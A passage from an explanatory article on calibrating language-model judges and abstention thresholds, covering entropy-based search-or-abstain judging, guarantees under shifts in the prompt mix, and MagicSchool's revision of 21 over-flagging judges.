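| Gram energy, calibrated | 97.9% | 96.7% | 93.6% | 86.0% |

The fixed thresholds ranged from 0.99 to 0.80 and carried no guarantee. Calibration helped, but these percentages don't show how many answers users would have received. A very strict threshold can produce a large difference by withholding almost every answer. The team also added artificial noise to the sets of responses, which may have made bad answers easier to spot as outliers. An error that all the samples share would get a high Gram energy and pass.

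### A judge that can search or abstain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set a threshold on the entropy of the judge's own verdicts. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is true or false without seeing a reference answer. If the entropy of the verdict is low enough, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system runs a web search, gives the judge the top three results and asks for a new verdict. If the entropy is still too high under a second threshold, the system abstains and marks the case for human review.

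For each dataset, the team used the upper bound described above to calibrate both thresholds together on half of 2,000 questions, then tested them on the other half. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B judging its own answers with a target of at most 20% wrong verdicts, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Dataset | Coverage without second step | Coverage with search | Wrong verdicts with search | Coverage with search, corrected for all threshold pairs |
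|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

Only the last column has a guarantee that accounts for the search over threshold pairs. On Natural Questions, correcting for this search removes nearly all of the coverage. The correction is more conservative than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts. The uncorrected version also stayed below the target on average, though that doesn't show that it did so on 95% of the splits. Even without the correction, a stricter target of 5% reduced coverage to 12% on TriviaQA and to zero on the other three datasets.

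The team credits the retrieved evidence for the higher coverage, but one of its controls suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on that evidence. When the judge got the second prompt without search results, coverage rose from 5% to 57% on HotpotQA, compared with 74% with results, and from 59% to 83% on TriviaQA. This control is worth running before paying for searches in a similar system. The searches also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions.

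The verdicts treated as correct came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model. With Qwen3 14B as the judge and a target of 15%, coverage on Natural Questions was 56% with these verdicts but 0% when an answer had to match the reference exactly.

### When the prompts change

All of these guarantees depend on future prompts resembling the calibration set. Suppose that, at a given threshold, 4% of accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, and 16% of accepted answers to hard ones. If half the accepted answers are to hard questions, the overall error rate is 10%. If three quarters are, it rises to 13%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

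*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions with a limit of 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single threshold broke the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. A change in how the prompts are written can also invalidate the guarantee, but the team found that recalibrating on the new prompts can restore it.

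One solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as hard science questions, and to fall back on a broader group when a narrow one has too few labels or its threshold rejects the question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same models either answered nothing or still exceeded the limit slightly. The method also can't protect a group that nobody has defined.

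A threshold can still work after some changes. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, only 40% to 47% of the top-three results overlapped with the original ones. The old thresholds still kept the share of wrong verdicts below every target, and coverage changed by no more than six percentage points. The researchers recommend recalibrating whenever the task, the tested model or the judge changes. A company can't always tell when the mix of prompts has shifted, so it should also keep labelling a small random sample of accepted responses after release.

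### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem because its judges flagged far too much. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as unsafe advice to a student or a truncated response. Before the revision, a second model rechecked 140,000 flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the judge's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become worse.

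The company now requires most of its judges to flag a response on three to five separate runs before the response reaches the main review queue. It also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count. With these changes, the number of flags on a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic prompts and responses fell from 4,002 to 88. The number of confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision increased from 0.6% to 48.9%.

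Requiring repeated runs to agree explains only part of the drop in flags. On the three judges the team tested, using three runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40% on its own, compared with 98% for all the changes together. Five of the 21 judges still use a single run. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rubric changes the main cause, which fits the earlier point that repetition can't remove a judge's consistent errors.

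The 49% result is also not very general. The team tuned the judges on the same benchmark, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all the new ones. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were truncated or malformed responses, so the figure provides little evidence about flags for student safety.

Requiring all runs to agree can cause the system to miss real failures. If a judge flags a real failure on 90% of runs, five runs will all flag it only 59% of the time. To save money, the system stops at the first run that passes the response, so one mistaken pass keeps a failure out of the main queue. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses for a queue that helps staff improve the product, but warn against using the rule for live moderation.

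To check for misses, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. The revised judges caught all of them. But for a judge that caught 12 out of 12, the 95% interval for the true detection rate starts at 73.5%, and for one that caught 79 out of 79, it starts at 95.4%. These bounds apply only to failures like the ones in the set. The team had removed borderline cases and kept only examples that both human reviewers and several language models recognized as failures. It also used the set to choose the final version of each judge, and rejected any version of the most critical judges that missed a case.

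The set is good at catching bad changes. With it, the team caught and rejected a new student safety rubric that passed a response ignoring a student's distress. But the set can't show how many moderate or unexpected failures the judges miss in real use. To estimate that, people would need to read a random sample of the responses that the judges passed. If they read 300 and found no failures, the failure rate among passed responses would be below about 1%, which still allows up to 1,000 missed failures in every 100,000. Responses with split verdicts, which MagicSchool already records separately, would be a good place to look for more failures.
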